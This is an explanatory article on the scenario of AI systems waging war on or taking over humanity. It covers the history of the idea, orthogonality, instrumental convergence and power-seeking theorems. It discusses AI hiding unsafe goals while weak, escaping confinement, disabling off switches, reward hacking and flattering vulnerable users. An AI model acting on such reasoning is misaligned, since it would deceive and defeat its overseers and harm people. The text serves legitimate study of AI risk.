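# Machines with independent goals waging war on humanity: the scenario and the case against it

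## The scenario and where it comes from

In a hypothetical war of machines against humanity, artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than people pursue their own goals and fight or displace humanity in the process. Novelists and film-makers have used the idea for over a century. Mathematicians, engineers and philosophers have debated it as a forecast since the 1960s, usually as part of a larger idea called the technological Singularity. This is a supposed point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee or steer. The Singularity's best-known advocate, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects people and machines to merge rather than fight.

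War means large-scale, sustained violence between parties that each pursue a goal. Takeover is a broader term for AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against people's will, whether by force or by other means such as fraud or blackmail. Loss of control is broader still and covers any state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, whether or not anyone fought over it. If a population willingly handed its decisions to machines and found a generation later that it could not take them back, it would have lost control without a takeover or a war.

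The use of AI by people against other people is a different danger. When a government sends autonomous drones across a border, the machines serve somebody's purpose, and the old remedies (deterrence, treaties, military victory) still apply. In the machine-war scenario, no human holds the aim that the machines pursue. Some cases are hard to classify. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a 2015 review for Scientific American, the neuroscientist Christof Koch imagined a trading program built to maximise investment returns by any means, which triggers a war and makes billions by hedging the stocks of the affected industries. People gave the program the goal of making money, but nobody chose to start a war for it, so the case narrowly fits the machine-war scenario.

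### Butler, Čapek and Turing

The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a Christchurch newspaper, the *Press*. Butler applied Darwin's theory, then four years old, to machines such as steam engines and watches. He argued that machines were changing far faster than animals or plants, that their usefulness to people shaped them as natural selection shapes living things, and that humanity would eventually become the inferior race. He imagined the machines as free of jealousy, avarice and ambition. They would treat people kindly, roughly as people treat horses and dogs, because they would depend on humans to feed them, repair them and build their young. The only war in the letter is one Butler wanted people to start. He proposed that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed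 against them", and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) develops the joke into a more serious argument. It includes *The Book of the Machines*, a treatise by an imaginary author who fears no existing machine, only how quickly machines are becoming something else. He pictures complacent people replying that machines will enslave humans "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches", with no clash of desires and therefore no battle, and that most people will accept this in return for cheaper food and clothing. The prospect horrifies him, and he wants his country to destroy every mechanical improvement of the past three hundred years.

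The Czech playwright Karel Čapek introduced war into the scenario with his 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which also brought the word "robot" into fiction, from a Slavonic word for forced labour. In the play, manufactured workers seize the world's firearms, telegraphs, railways and ships and issue a manifesto that orders the killing of all mankind but spares factories, mines and raw materials, since work must not stop. The play already contains much of what later films used, including the siege, but it is shrewder about the causes of the revolt than many of its successors. Dr Gall, one of the robots' makers, confesses that he secretly altered their "irritability", and he traces their hatred of everything human to that change. He also curses the European governments that taught robots to be soldiers. Humans had therefore armed the robots for their own wars before the robots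 had any reason to fight them. The makers plan to escape by sea with the manuscript that holds the secret of robot manufacture and dictate terms to the robots, who cannot reproduce without it, but the director's wife has just burned it.

In 1951, Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", in the way that Butler's *Erewhon* describes.

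### Good, Vinge and the Singularity

The British mathematician I. J. Good described how machines might pull so far ahead. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the first ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this the intelligence explosion. It is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, and each round makes the next faster or larger. Whether the loop would keep accelerating or slow to a stop is still in dispute.

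Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most of the later debate is about that condition, which Good put in a subordinate clause. He advocated building the machine, and opened his paper by asserting that the survival of man depends on building it early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would do so in the twentieth century, which turned out to be wrong. He also thought the machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which describes present-day AI rather well.

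Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, did most to popularise the word Singularity, though John von Neumann had used it decades earlier with ordinary technical progress in mind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He argued that natural selection tests an invention by letting animals live or die with it, while people can run the test in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests much faster still would be as far beyond people as people are beyond the lower animals, and Vinge thought no one could reliably predict what would happen after that. He added that he would be surprised if the event came before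 2005 or after 2030. The later date has not yet passed, and some people in the industry think the event has begun. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", though he described a continuing exponential curve with no single tipping point.

Vinge thought Good had captured the runaway but ignored its worst consequences. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He did not expect confinement to work, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its captors would have years of its own time to come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He also doubted built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine plainly less capable than unrestricted ones, and human competition would favour the unrestricted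 ones. He thought competition would defeat a ban too, since advances in automation bring such economic and military advantage that outlawing them merely ensures that somebody else gets them first.

Vinge then tied the Singularity to the end of humanity. "The physical extinction of the human race is one possibility," he wrote, but he doubted it was the scariest one. He asked readers to think of the different ways people relate to animals.

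Vinge makes a substantive case that superhuman machines are coming and that people will not be able to confine them. He gives little reason to think such machines would harm people beyond the comparison with animals, and the essay describes no war. He also describes another possible route to the Singularity, in which people amplify their own intelligence through computers and networks.

Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at Reading University, used the same comparison in his book *March of the Machines* (1997) and in years of interviews. He told Roy Christopher, in the interview *Kevin Warwick*, that humans are in charge of the earth because they have intelligence and the power to act on it, so something more intelligent and more powerful will most likely take charge instead. Warwick answered the objection that people can always switch a machine off in an essay, where he wrote that an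 army that switched off its own machines would be open to attack and that nobody could now switch off the internet. He foresaw humans being farmed and perhaps kept as pets. The Independent reported that he told a meeting that people are not nice to less intelligent creatures, so they cannot rely on intelligent robots being nice to them.

The switch-off argument is a good one and has aged well. The farm is less convincing, because people keep cows for milk and beef, and a machine has no use for either. John Durant, who reviewed the book for the *New Statesman*, complained that Warwick habitually credits machines with human motives. In one passage, the chess computer Deep Blue deliberately lets Garry Kasparov win a match. Warwick's own way out was brain implants. He told *Scientific American* that those who refuse them will become a subspecies, like today's cows.

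Kurzweil shares the enthusiasm for joining brains to machines but almost none of the pessimism. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, and he repeated both dates in 2024.

### Malice and indifference

In films such as *The Terminator* (1984), a computer becomes self-aware, turns on humanity at once, and sends armed robots against the survivors in a long fight that the heroes might win. Researchers who worry about AI mostly find this as silly as their critics do. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Singularity Institute in San Francisco, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) dismiss the "robot rebellion" as science fiction, arguing that AI systems have no reason to develop a primate's resentment of low status. They worry instead that a superintelligent AI (one far more intelligent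 than any person) would be indifferent to people and may have other uses for the scarce resources they need to survive. It might, for instance, harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy if that served its goals better than supporting human life. People would then be unlikely to survive, even though the AI didn't hate them. The physicist Stephen Hawking made the same point with the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric scheme who floods an anthill without having anything against ants.

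The two versions also differ on timing. Yudkowsky and colleagues think the outcome could come quickly, because they take software to be the bottleneck. By the time someone writes the right program, there may be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. They concede that improvements also get harder to make, since researchers find the easy ones first. On their account, the outcome could also go unnoticed until late, and there may never be a front line. An AI with unsafe goals would have reason to imitate a safe one while it was weak, because people who saw through it would destroy it before it could achieve its goals.

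The philosopher Nick Bostrom attributes the film version to a "good story bias". A plot needs an enemy with motives the audience can recognise and a contest that either side could win. There would be no such contest if a machine released a lethal germ everywhere on the same night.

The film version requires machines with something like human hatred, and sides matched closely enough for a long fight. The researchers' version doesn't need the hatred, but it requires the machines to have a much larger advantage over humans, and in its fast form it is barely a war. Ridiculing the Terminator therefore doesn't refute the researchers' argument, and evidence for their argument is not yet evidence for a war. Butler is closer to the researchers than to Hollywood, but he differs from them in that his machines depend on people and therefore treat them well.

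### The argument as a chain of premises

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, reviewed the case for concern as a set of three claims. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100; if they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow; and an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. The last claim packs a great deal into the word "uncontrolled". To reach a war, the argument has to go more slowly:

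1. People build machines more capable than people are.
2. Those machines have independent goals.
3. Those goals conflict with human interests.
4. The machines could win.
5. No settlement between the two sides holds.
6. Nothing else, such as a merger, removes the conflict.

In 1993 the first premise was the most disputed. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Another minority suspected that they might be ten billion times too weak, in which case the Singularity might never come. The debate has since shifted to the later premises.

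In the second premise, independent goals are aims that reliably guide a machine's behaviour and that its makers and users did not intend. A machine can have such goals without having feelings. Good (1962) answered the objection that a machine without pleasure or pain cannot have motives by saying that homing missiles behave as if they had them. *The Book of the Machines* had made much the same argument about a potato, which sends its shoots across a dark cellar towards the window. The degree to which an AI system's goals agree with what people want of it is usually called alignment, and a lack of alignment is called misalignment.

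A goal that nobody intended may still be harmless, so the scenario needs a separate premise to explain why machines would come into conflict with humans. Koch, following Bostrom, holds that the danger depends more on a machine's ultimate goals than on its intelligence, and repeats the standard example of an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips and which turns the whole planet into factories for them. The example rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. If the thesis holds, almost any goal will lead to conflict when a machine pursues it hard enough, even if the goal isn't hostile.

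The fourth premise relies on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead great enough for its holder to overcome all opposition. The fifth is needed because being able to win a war is not a reason to fight one. Even the winner suffers losses, so a side that could win may still do better from a deal. Two things can prevent a deal. People may lack leverage, meaning anything they can withhold from an AI or make it lose, which would give it a reason to bargain with them. The manuscript in Čapek's play was leverage until it was burned. Or the two sides may face a commitment problem, in which both prefer a deal to fighting but neither can trust the other to keep it.

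"Merger" in the last premise means joining human minds with AI until the two work as one. The most likely tool for this is a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals to it, or both.

The war requires all six premises to be true, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. But humanity is not always safe if one premise is false. If the fifth is false, people and machines live on agreed terms, which may be good or bad. If people give up control voluntarily, as Butler's complacent readers do, the fourth and fifth never apply, and humanity loses its say without a war. The sections below examine each premise in turn, beginning with what it would take for a machine to have a goal of its own. The discussion of who would win also covers how capable machines may become.

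## What it means for a machine to have its own goals

Most of the debate about AI relies, often tacitly, on an account of goals that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett worked out for chess computers. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) argued that a human opponent can best predict such a machine's next move by asking which move would be best for a player trying to win. He called this the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent, assigning it the information and goals that fit its situation, and predicting that it will do whatever serves those goals. The opponent could in principle trace every current through the circuits instead, but this is hopeless in practice. Following the program step by step was also impractical, because the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict that way.

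On this account, a machine has a goal if ascribing that goal to it reliably predicts its behaviour in a wide range of circumstances. The machine doesn't need to be conscious. Dennett pointed out that this way of predicting behaviour works regardless of what a system is made of, where it came from or whether it is aware of anything, and that people who refuse to use it against a chess computer will keep losing. A machine also doesn't need to feel hatred to pursue a goal that does harm. In Hawking's example, a person in charge of a hydroelectric project floods an anthill without any malice towards the ants.

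Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, recognised that the definition could seem too generous, since almost anything behaves as if it wanted something. His example was a lectern, which acts exactly like a thing that wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world. He ruled it out because everybody already knew it would stay put, so attributing a desire to it predicts nothing new. He also denied that goals depend only on the observer. People can choose whether to take the stance, but whether its predictions come true is a matter of fact. He argued that Martians who could predict every particle in a stockbroker's body would still miss something real if they failed to see that countless different finger movements would have placed the same order.

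Dennett thought that when a person's behaviour is contradictory enough, no fact settles what that person wants. The same must be true of some machines. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's ideas for AI safety researchers, reasonably concludes that people should ask how far it makes sense to treat a system as an agent instead of arguing over whether it is one.

### Instructed, learned and unintended goals

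An instruction gives a model a goal in words, as when a user asks for a train timetable or a company's system prompt, a standing note to its chatbot, tells it to be polite. This goal is part of the model's input and lasts only until the conversation ends or the company deletes the note. During training, developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well. This may give the model a tendency that persists in every conversation, whatever the user types. A tendency to answer truthfully, for example, would be a desirable learned goal.

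A machine's goal is independent if the aim that best predicts its behavior differs from the aim its makers and users had in mind. This mismatch can arise when the machine takes a badly worded instruction literally, or it can come from training without any instruction at all.

A thermostat barely passes Dennett's test. It switches the boiler on and off as if it wanted the room at a certain temperature. But Dennett noted that the same mechanism, connected to other parts, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little in it is specific to warmth. Its makers chose whatever goal it has. A faulty thermostat that overheats the house hasn't acquired a new goal, because it won't look for another way to heat the house when someone cuts the wire.

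A chess program steers the board towards checkmate however its opponent plays, which makes its goal far more robust than the thermostat's. But the goal is extremely narrow, and the program does nothing if the opponent tips over the board or stops entering moves. As with the thermostat, the makers intended the goal.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if somebody has switched it off. Suppose it disables its off switch so that it can fetch the coffee. Philosophers call disabling the switch an instrumental goal, a means to an end, as opposed to a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake. The user wanted coffee, but nobody wanted the robot to ignore an order to stop. If "fetches coffee even after an order to stop" predicts the robot's behavior better than "fetches coffee when asked", the robot has an independent goal, even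 though that goal came from an innocent request. An agent that blocks its switch in one run out of a hundred, and complies when the user rewords the order, has done something dangerous, but its behavior is too inconsistent to show that it has a goal.

The last case is a language model (a system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more of it, such as the one behind ChatGPT) playing a villain. When a novelist asks it to voice a tyrant plotting to exterminate mankind, the threats it writes predict very little about what it will do next. If the novelist then asks for a soup recipe, the model drops the role and supplies one. Both replies are predicted by a tendency to supply the text that users ask for, which its makers intended. The villain's goals belong to the story, but the model could still do harm if it had access to someone's bank account and played the part there. If it took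 up the villain's part whenever it met a certain kind of situation, without being asked, no test of behaviour could distinguish the role from a goal.

### How training can produce a goal nobody chose

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing a final goal into it. They start with a network of numbers that does nothing useful, score its outputs, and adjust each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Developers choose the data and the scoring but not what the numbers come to encode, and they mostly cannot read what is encoded there.

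The simplest way for a machine to acquire the wrong goal is for its designers to reward something other than what they want. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung) describes game-playing agents that end up moving in circles indefinitely. The designers want an agent that plays well, but this is hard to measure, so they reward the points that the game awards, which good players tend to collect. Training strengthens any behaviour that earns points. Eventually the agent finds a spot where it can earn the same points repeatedly by circling. This earns more than playing the game properly, so the agent learns to do little else. Without any malfunction, it has become very good at collecting points instead of playing well. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) points out that much the same happens when schools teach to the test.

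A goal can also match what developers want during training and diverge from it elsewhere. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an example on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Companies train chatbots partly on users' approval, such as a thumbs-up, which both helpful and flattering answers earn. If none of the people giving the ratings is close to a mental breakdown, helping them and flattering them may score about equally well, and training can settle on whichever tendency is easier to learn. After its release, the chatbot meets users on the edge of psychosis, who would be helped by being told to get some sleep and flattered by being told they are the chosen one. Some chatbots flattered them, although the same systems recommend sleep when someone describes the situation and asks what to do. Soares added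 that OpenAI used the system prompt to tell one over-flattering model to stop flattering users, and that this largely didn't work.

He admits that the example is ambiguous, because the raters may have rewarded flattery, in which case the reward itself was at fault, as it was in the game. Evolution is his clearer example. Natural selection in effect scored early humans on how many descendants they left, and it gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led to a healthy diet in their surroundings, and the problem became visible only when their descendants could manufacture foods like Oreos.

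### Orthogonality and its critics

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If so, a very intelligent machine would not necessarily give up a goal that seems pointless to people. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, so being good at it does not determine which goal a machine has. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, asks readers to imagine an alien who credibly offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make lots of paperclips, and a machine that valued paperclips for their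 own sake could use the same reasoning.

Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so doesn't stay intelligent for long. More importantly, he claimed only that the combinations are possible, so the thesis does not predict which goals machines will have. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum essay of April 2026, accepts that a machine could understand human morality perfectly without caring about it, but argues that agents which arise, improve themselves and survive competition will not have a random assortment of goals. That argument is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, but it shows that a case for danger also needs some account of which goals are likely.

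In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object to how the orthogonality thesis is used. They reduce the standard argument to two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which covers everything people can do and more. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal.

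People can step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess against a small child, for example, may decide to let the child win. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine with general intelligence could do the same and might drop a foolish goal, while a machine that can't step back is limited to its task, like a chess program, and poses no threat to the species. They imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Those who warn of the risk suppose that AlphaGo+++ could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that it could work all this out but could never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go.

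The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that no such line exists. He grants that the machine can consider all of these thoughts. But to judge whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, a paperclip maximiser needs a standard, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, giving up its goal is nearly always a mistake. It would switch in unusual circumstances, for instance if a stronger machine offered it a huge number of paperclips for changing its goal and threatened to destroy it and every paperclip in reach if it refused.

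Dung also argues that a superintelligent machine might give the best answers in the world to moral questions and have no motive to act on them. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it, which seems to imply that a machine with full moral knowledge would behave well. Dung answers that this principle is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the principle implies only that its judgement wasn't sincere, which Dung calls "not comforting."

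Häggström and Dung make the stronger argument, but their reply works best for a machine with a single clear final goal against which it can measure every alternative. People are not like that. Häggström doubts whether humans have final goals at all, and thinks they often change their minds because they are confused about what they want. If training leaves machines with a mix of tendencies that are only partly consistent, reflection might well change their goals. It might improve them, but nothing guarantees that, and developers would have to worry about goals that shifted after they had checked them.

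The dispute matters less than the title of Müller and Cannon's paper suggests. They concede that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. Dung notes that a machine might overpower humanity by being better than people at a few strategically important things, without being better at everything.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on wants nobody chose

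In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplements, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods not only can but normally will produce machines with wants that nobody chose. Their notion of wanting is close to Dennett's. In *Resources for Chapter 3* they define it as reliably steering the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes, with or without feelings. *The Road to Wanting* attributes the simplest forms of this behaviour to amoebas and thermostats, but not to rocks.

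*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* argues that training AI systems to succeed also makes them more persistent. Companies want systems that can solve big, difficult problems, and a system that keeps trying and works around obstacles will solve more of them. The paper holds that this drive comes automatically, and that it helps even when the target isn't quite right. It cites the conduct of OpenAI's model o1 in a computer security exercise, and stresses that o1 was trained to solve puzzles generally, not to hack.

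Soares told Clearer Thinking that AI systems are "grown rather than crafted", so developers who dislike a behaviour can't find the line of code responsible and change it. Many different drives would produce good scores in training, and only some of them match what the developers wanted. The mismatch hardly shows while a system is weak. As the system grows more capable, it gains options that its training never covered, and drives that used to coincide with human wishes can diverge from them. Similarly, natural selection favoured the human sex drive because it led to offspring, but birth control lets people satisfy that drive without reproducing.

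The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, objected that developers had far better control over GPT-5 than over GPT-3, so they might be on the way to solving the problem. Soares answered that a system that cared about the right things would look increasingly helpful, but so would one with strange drives that only overlapped with those things in training. Developers therefore can't tell from the improvement which kind they have built. They can tell only from cases where the two would act differently, and Soares counts AI flattering psychotic users among them.

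The reasoning is valid, but those cases support less than he claims. They suggest unintended and sometimes very harmful drives for something like approval, but they do not show a system seeking approval through plans spanning months and many conversations, which is roughly the kind of aim a war would require.

The evolutionary analogy has weaknesses too. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not make them want it. A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of writing about what people want before developers start to shape its behavior, so it may already have something like the right concepts for later training to use. Natural selection also had no foresight, whereas animal breeders have deliberately selected for tameness and often got it.

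The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He grants that the worry about alien drives has force, but finds it less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for systems of intermediate capability. His main reason is that developers don't need to build systems that choose actions for their distant consequences. That is a good reason if developers refrain from building such systems, but they have a commercial incentive to build them, since a system that can pursue a long project alone is worth more.

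### LeCun and the view that people set the goals

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects this picture. He holds that people set machines' goals and will continue to. In his view, the urge to dominate comes from humans' evolution as a social species and has nothing to do with intelligence, so machines will lack it unless somebody builds it in. He wants future AI systems to have explicit objectives, with guardrails that engineers design and the machine cannot alter.

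The computer scientist Ernest Davis had reached a similar position in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He reasoned that a machine able to manipulate people would have to understand their morality, and he did not see why it would then be hard to make it follow that morality. He proposed naming a number of admirable dead people and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He chose dead people because Bostrom would predict that the machine would tamper with the opinions of living ones.

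Davis has turned out to be right about understanding. Language models can give a fair account of what almost any well-documented person would have disapproved of, and they usually follow reasonable instructions. But the dispute is about whether a system that understands what people want will act on it, and the flattering chatbots are a difficult case for his view. They could describe the right course but took another, and a plain instruction did not eliminate the habit, because instructions work only through the tendencies training has already produced.

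LeCun can answer that this counts against language models, which he has long regarded as a dead end, but not against his own design. Building the objective into the machinery might narrow the gap between the goal engineers specify and the goal the machine pursues, but it would not ensure that they specify what they mean. People also set the reward for the game-playing agents, which went round in circles. LeCun expects engineers to correct such faults as they find them, as they did with jet engines, and this is reasonable as long as they can still switch off a faulty machine.

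### Whether language models have stable goals

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, doubts that language models have any goals of their own. He argues that living things must constantly maintain themselves or die, and that evolution turned this need into an inner drive that is the source of their values. In his view, a language model has no such need. It produces text for other people and gets its goals from their prompts, so it has no motive to enslave or exterminate anyone. He adds that these models absorb human values along with human knowledge, so orthogonality doesn't apply to them. The engineer Eric Drexler also thinks the example of biology misleads people. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) begins from the fact that every intelligence known until now evolved, which has shaped what people expect of intelligence in general.

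Heylighen explains well why animals have goals, but he doesn't show that self-maintenance is the only possible source of them. A machine that reliably steers towards an outcome can harm people in its way whether or not it has a metabolism. His point about human values is also only partly reassuring, because the human record that models learn from contains a good deal of ambition and cruelty.

Measurements give the sceptics better support. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested how fully models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI use their abilities when a larger task calls for them. Most models estimated a block's height from noisy measurements reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was part of a larger one. The researchers concluded that most models are not fully goal-directed. But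 they measured how well models pursue a goal that somebody has given them. A poor result might mean that a model has no steady aim, or that some other tendency is pulling it off course, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the second possibility.

The models in that test also date from early 2025, and AI systems have since become much better at long tasks. Soares thinks this matters a great deal. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* he claims that AI systems' failure at long tasks and their apparent lack of wants are more or less the same fact. To finish a month's work, a system has to keep steering towards the result through every setback, and that is what he means by wanting.

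If Soares is right, stable goals will come with competence, but they need not be independent goals. A system that works doggedly for a month on its user's request, and stops when told to, fits his description and has no aim that its user didn't give it. The problem arises if it keeps working after the user tells it to stop, like the robot with the coffee.

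## Why a machine's goals might set it against people

According to one argument, a machine whose goal isn't obviously dangerous would still come into conflict with people because of the means it would need. A machine that counts the grains of sand on Boracay for the sake of counting, for example, can't count if it isn't running, so it has a reason to stay switched on. It also needs equipment and energy, which people want for other things. And people are a threat to it, because they may decide that the count is a waste of money and switch it off. The same reasoning applies to a machine that wanted paperclips or digits of pi.

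The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom named it the instrumental convergence thesis four years later. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) summarises the reasoning, which comes from economics. An agent that breaks certain rules of consistent choice can lose out to others who notice. If it would always pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, coffee for juice and juice for tea, somebody could keep trading it the same three drinks and collect a penny each time. A machine that understood this would modify itself to behave more like the rational agent of economics textbooks, and such an agent can use extra resources and continued existence for nearly any goal. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary, the machine would copy itself, break into other computers and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.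 The "drives" are tendencies rather than feelings, and Omohundro says they will be present unless somebody specifically counteracts them.

Bostrom's list of such means has five items: survival, unchanged final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Unchanged goals are on the list because, as Häggström's paperclip maximiser would notice, a machine that gives up its goal will usually achieve less of it. To get from this list to a conflict with people, the argument needs four steps:

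1. The machine has a final goal and chooses effective means to it.
2. The items on Bostrom's list would help with almost any final goal, in a wide range of situations.
3. The machine will therefore probably pursue them.
4. It will pursue them far enough to take what people need, or to take away their power to stop it.

Bostrom's definition moves in one sentence from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent is likely to pursue. Critics have concentrated on that step and on the next, from seeking some power to seeking so much that humanity loses control of its future. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates both gaps with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Most people pursue some money, far fewer rob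 banks for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over the human race. A machine might likewise find power useful without seeking it, or seek some power without seeking that much.

### The theorem and a small case

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed a formal version of the thesis, and most later theorems about power-seeking build on it. They used Markov decision processes, which are simple mathematical models of an agent making a series of choices. The model world has a finite number of states. Each action moves the agent to a new state, sometimes with an element of chance, and a reward function assigns a number to every state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the largest possible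 discounted total reward. Turner and colleagues keep the world fixed, vary the reward function, and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

In a simple example, an agent has two buttons. One shuts it down for good. The other opens a room with three doors, and the agent can go through any one of them and stay there. It cares only about where it ends up, so four outcomes matter. If their values are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Shutdown is then best one time in four, and the optimal policy avoids it the other three times. With n doors, the probability of avoiding shutdown is n/(n + 1), or 99 per cent for 99 doors.

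The result doesn't need a random draw. Any four different values, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest value in only six of them. Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting rearrangements like these. They prove that when an agent maximises its long-run average reward and has several places where it could settle, most rearrangements of any reward function make it optimal to avoid settling in any given one. Shutdown is one such place, because a shut-down agent can never leave its state, so optimal policies tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, optimal policies tend to avoid being eaten by the nearest ghost, even though most of the reward functions look nothing like the game's usual score.

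The paper also defines power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the number finite for a very patient agent. If the values in the small case are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the room with three doors has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three.

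Turner and colleagues state outright that they do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. Their agents behave optimally in finite worlds that they can see completely, whereas real trained systems are rarely optimal. Even in the model, more power isn't always the better choice, and they construct a case where the action leading to greater power is optimal only a third of the time. The theorem covers avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that agents would also tend to seize resources at other agents' expense. The theorem also requires agents to be somewhat patient, because an agent with a discount rate of zero cares only about its next reward and gains nothing by keeping its options open.

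Davis makes the practical objection that engineers can prevent a robot from avoiding shutdown. They can build in a device, somewhere the robot can't reach, that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal. This is sensible advice for a robot with one body, but it gives less protection against software that can copy itself to other people's computers.

### The objection that machines have no drive to dominate

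LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay, that the urge to dominate comes from human evolution and not from intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument. He defines intelligence as skill at finding means to an end, whatever that end is, and thinks that people who expect clever machines to want power are projecting human psychology onto them.

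Bostrom can agree with nearly all of this, since it is close to his own orthogonality thesis. The argument from instrumental convergence doesn't need a drive to dominate. The agent with the two buttons has no ambition, fear of death or evolutionary history. It has only four randomly drawn numbers, yet it avoids shutdown three times in four. Turner and colleagues present their theorem partly as an answer to the charge of anthropomorphism, because the tendency comes from the structure of the choices rather than from anything human in the agent. They are right about this, so the objection doesn't address the argument from instrumental convergence.

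A machine won't inherit the love of power that evolution gave people, which has some effect on how much power it would seek. A person who loves power for its own sake never has enough and will sacrifice a lot to get more, whereas a machine that wants power only as a means has no reason to seek more once further power stops helping. But the machine also won't inherit the pity and affection that evolution gave people.

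### What random goals predict

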